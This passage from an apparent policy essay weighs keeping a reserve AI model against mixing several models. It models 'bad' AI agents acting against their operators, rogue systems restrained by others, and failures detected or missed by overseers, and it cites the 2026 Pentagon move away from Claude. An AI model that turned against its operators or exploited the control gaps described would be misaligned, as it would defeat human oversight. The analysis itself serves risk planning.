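A reserve would not prevent the ordinary loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, because the firms would all still use the same model until it failed. To avoid that loss, they would have to use different models in normal operation. The theorem is relevant to a reserve because it shows that competition can't be relied on to produce variety, even when it would benefit everyone.

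### When does mixing models reduce danger?

Using several models at once provides variety, but it also gives more models the chance to do harm. Suppose some models are "bad" (they would deliberately act against their operators) and nobody can tell which ones. An operator can give all the work to its most trusted model or divide it among several. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) framed this choice in terms of whether danger is a convex or a concave function of the share of bad models.

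Let D(x) be the probability of disaster when a share x of the work goes to bad models. D is convex if danger grows faster as the share rises, and concave if most of the danger comes with the first few bad models. For a convex function, the value at an average is never higher than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality).

Take any share x, and compare it with a gamble in which all the work goes to bad models with probability x and none of it does otherwise. The average share in the gamble is also x, so if D is convex,

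D(x) ≤ x × D(1) + (1 − x) × D(0)

Before the operator divides the work, the share is a random number X, because nobody knows which models are bad. Averaging both sides over X gives

E[D(X)] ≤ E[X] × D(1) + (1 − E[X]) × D(0)

The left side is the danger from the mixture, and the right side is the danger from a single model whose chance of being bad equals the mixture's average. If the models are equally trusted, mixing them is at least as safe as using one when D is convex, and at least as dangerous when D is concave. If one model is more trusted than the rest, mixing is as safe as using that model alone only if D is convex enough to make up for including worse models.

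Whether danger is convex depends partly on how the operator organises the work. Suppose a company picks two agents at random to approve a large payment, and a theft succeeds only if both are bad. If half the agents are bad, the chance of theft is 25%, so danger is convex. Now suppose there are two such payments, a single agent handles each, and one theft would ruin the company. If half the agents are bad, the chance of ruin is 75%, so danger is concave.

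In the table, the most trusted model has a 5% chance of being bad, and the models' chances are independent. In each mixture, half the agents run on one model and half on another.

| Chance of disaster | Most trusted model alone | Mixed with a second model that has a 5% chance of being bad | Mixed with a second model that has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents must approve one payment | 5% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
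| One agent handles each of two payments | 5% | 7.4% | 14.6% |

If each payment needs two approvals, mixing in an equally trusted second model roughly halves the risk. Mixing in the less trusted model slightly increases it, even though a half-bad set of agents is less than half as dangerous as a fully bad one. Mixing in that model helps only if a half-bad set causes disaster less than 23% of the time. This limit falls to about 8% if shared training faults raise the chance that both models are bad from 0.75% to 4%.

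*“Redundant” AI alignment*, an essay on a personal website, considers a group of AI systems in which one may turn against people and the others try to stop it. If only the strongest system can stop a rogue, adding more systems does not help, and it does harm if stronger systems are more likely to go rogue. If the systems can combine their strength, adding more usually helps. For example, systems with strengths of 8 and 9 can together restrain one with a strength of 10, but not one with a strength of 100.

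In the essay's simulations, each system had an average 5% chance of going rogue. When the systems were fairly similar in strength, the estimated chance of disaster was almost certainly below 15% with ten systems and below 1% with 200. Once their strengths had spread far apart, the estimate was still quite likely to be above 10%, even with 200 systems. The essay assumes that systems go rogue independently and never help one another, and both assumptions make having more systems look safer. A reserve that is a year behind the active model might be unable to restrain it if it went rogue, so the reserve's main use would be to replace the active model after people had stopped it.

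### Keeping the reserve out of service

A standby reserve avoids the main danger of mixing models, because only one model works at a time. The share of work that goes to bad models is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't matter whether danger is a convex or concave function of that share.

Suppose the active model has a 5% chance of being bad and the reserve has a 15% chance. Operators detect a bad active model in time 60% of the time, but a bad reserve would go undetected after taking over. The chance that the active model is bad and disaster follows is 5% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15), or about 2.5%. If the operators also switch by mistake 2% of the time when the active model is good, that adds 0.3 percentage points. The total is 2.7%, compared with 5% for the active model alone. Mixing the same two models gave 5.4% or 14.6%.

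This advantage depends on operators catching a bad active model in time. If they never did but still made the mistaken switches, the risk would be 5.3%, slightly worse than having no reserve. The advantage also depends on the models being independent. If both are bad 4% of the time, the reserve is bad in four out of five cases where the active model is bad. The total risk then rises to 4.6%, so the reserve reduces it by less than a tenth.

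### Would the money do more good spent on the active model?

A developer could instead spend the reserve's budget on testing and repairing the active model. If this cut the probability of failure by a fraction x, it would save x × q × L on average. A reserve that could do all the active model's work would save s × q × L, so it is the better purchase when s is greater than x, however likely or costly the failure is. A reserve that could do only part of the work would avoid less of the loss, so it would need a higher s to be worth choosing.

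For a developer that has barely tested its model, more testing is a better use of money than a reserve. A few million dollars spent on basic tests might remove half of the serious flaws, while an untested reserve with no reliable way to detect failures might work one time in five. But testing usually brings diminishing returns, and a developer can remove only the flaws that it finds. Once another round of testing would cut the probability of failure by just 5%, even a mediocre reserve is a better use of the money. Testing and a reserve also reduce each other's value, since a reserve for a model that fails half as often saves half as much.

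### Another model to secure and understand

A thief could steal a reserve model, or a criminal could misuse it, but the same is true of every capable model, and there will probably be many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A reserve model adds little to that total, and its operators can store it offline because it has no customers. If thieves can already download a similar open-weight model, stealing the reserve would gain them little except a chance to practise attacks on it.

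The objection is stronger when the reserve is among the most capable models. Suppose theft of the weaker reserve in the worked example would cause $20 billion of harm and has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. That adds $40 million to the reserve's average yearly cost and raises its break-even probability of failure from 2.9% to 3.8%. Regulators might also overlook the weaker reserve. With today's methods, a model a year behind one trained with 10²⁶ operations takes only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below the EU's threshold, so rules based on training compute alone would not cover a model as capable as last year's best.

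People also learn less about a model they seldom use. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests. It has to handle about 3 million requests before there is a 95% chance that the mistake has appeared at least once. An active model that receives a million requests a day handles that many in three days. A reserve model tested on 10,000 cases a month takes 25 years.

Operators can narrow this gap by running the reserve on stored requests, which would take only a month at 100,000 a day. They could also choose another developer's retired model, which already has a record of ordinary use. Neither method shows how users and attackers would adapt to the reserve once it was in service. The reserve might still have an unknown flaw, but in an emergency it would replace a model with a serious known one, so operators don't need to understand the reserve as well as they once understood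 the active model.

### One model means one fix

A single model is easier to fix when someone finds a flaw, because one team can repair it once and send the correction to every service. With five models, five teams have to check their own model for the flaw, and the slowest may leave its customers exposed for weeks. Five models may also have more flaws between them, and each needs people who know it well.

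This is a good argument against dividing everyday work among many models, but a weaker one against a single reserve. With a reserve, most services would still run one active model and need only one correction. The reserve is for the time before that correction is ready, which may be short if the developer only has to change the model's instructions, but long if it has to retrain the model. The reserve's own team would have to check it for the same flaw, and that cost belongs in the testing budget.

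### Do rival and open-weight models already form a reserve?

An operator whose model fails can often buy another company's, which may be nearly as good. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 spanned roughly four months of progress. A rival's current model would therefore usually be stronger than a specially built reserve that is a year behind, and the rival's customers already pay for most of its training.

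The US military tried to make such a switch in 2026. During a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the military had six months to phase out Claude (Fortune, 2026). Possible replacements were available because OpenAI, Google and xAI had received contracts for advanced AI tools alongside Anthropic the previous July.

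Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* People familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that operators would also have to reconfigure the data going into the models and check that the replacements worked as expected. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

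Having rivals under contract therefore didn't make them a prepared reserve. The case also doesn't show whether a reserve needs to be independent, because the military was leaving Claude over a dispute about its use, and any competent model without the same restrictions would do. A rival is a less dependable backup against a shared flaw, because models from different developers have some errors in common.

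In the worked example, suppose a rival's model could do 80% of the work and would function after 35% of common-mode failures. The operator would pay only for testing and standby chips, at $55 million a year. The special reserve that is a year behind costs $75 million a year more but avoids only $300 million more per failure on average, so it's the better choice only if the yearly probability of failure exceeds 25%. If the rival's model would function after just 10% of failures, because it usually shares the flaw, that threshold falls to 2.3%. An operator should therefore test existing models first, and pay for a new one only if they all tend to fail where the active model does.

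Another advantage of open-weight models is that no company or government can switch off a copy that an operator already holds. But attackers can also download the model and spend as long as they like looking for weaknesses.

### Failures that leave no time to switch

A reserve may be least likely to work against the worst failures, like the sudden breakdowns that Christiano and Hubinger feared. Using a single average for the chance that the reserve works hides this problem. The weaker reserve in the worked example saves an average of $90 million a year when ordinary failures have a 2% yearly probability. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, a 50% chance of preventing it would make the reserve worth another $500 million a year. A 1% chance would add only $10 million, and the total of $100 million would still be less than the cost of $130 million.

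Anyone who justifies a reserve by the worst cases must therefore explain how it would still be usable in them. Keeping the weights and the switch out of the active model's reach would help, as would acting on early warnings before a failure spreads. Even a reserve that came too late to prevent the damage might help people restore hospitals and payments. In this example, each extra percentage point in the chance of averting the catastrophe is worth $10 million a year, so the reserve would break even at 4%.
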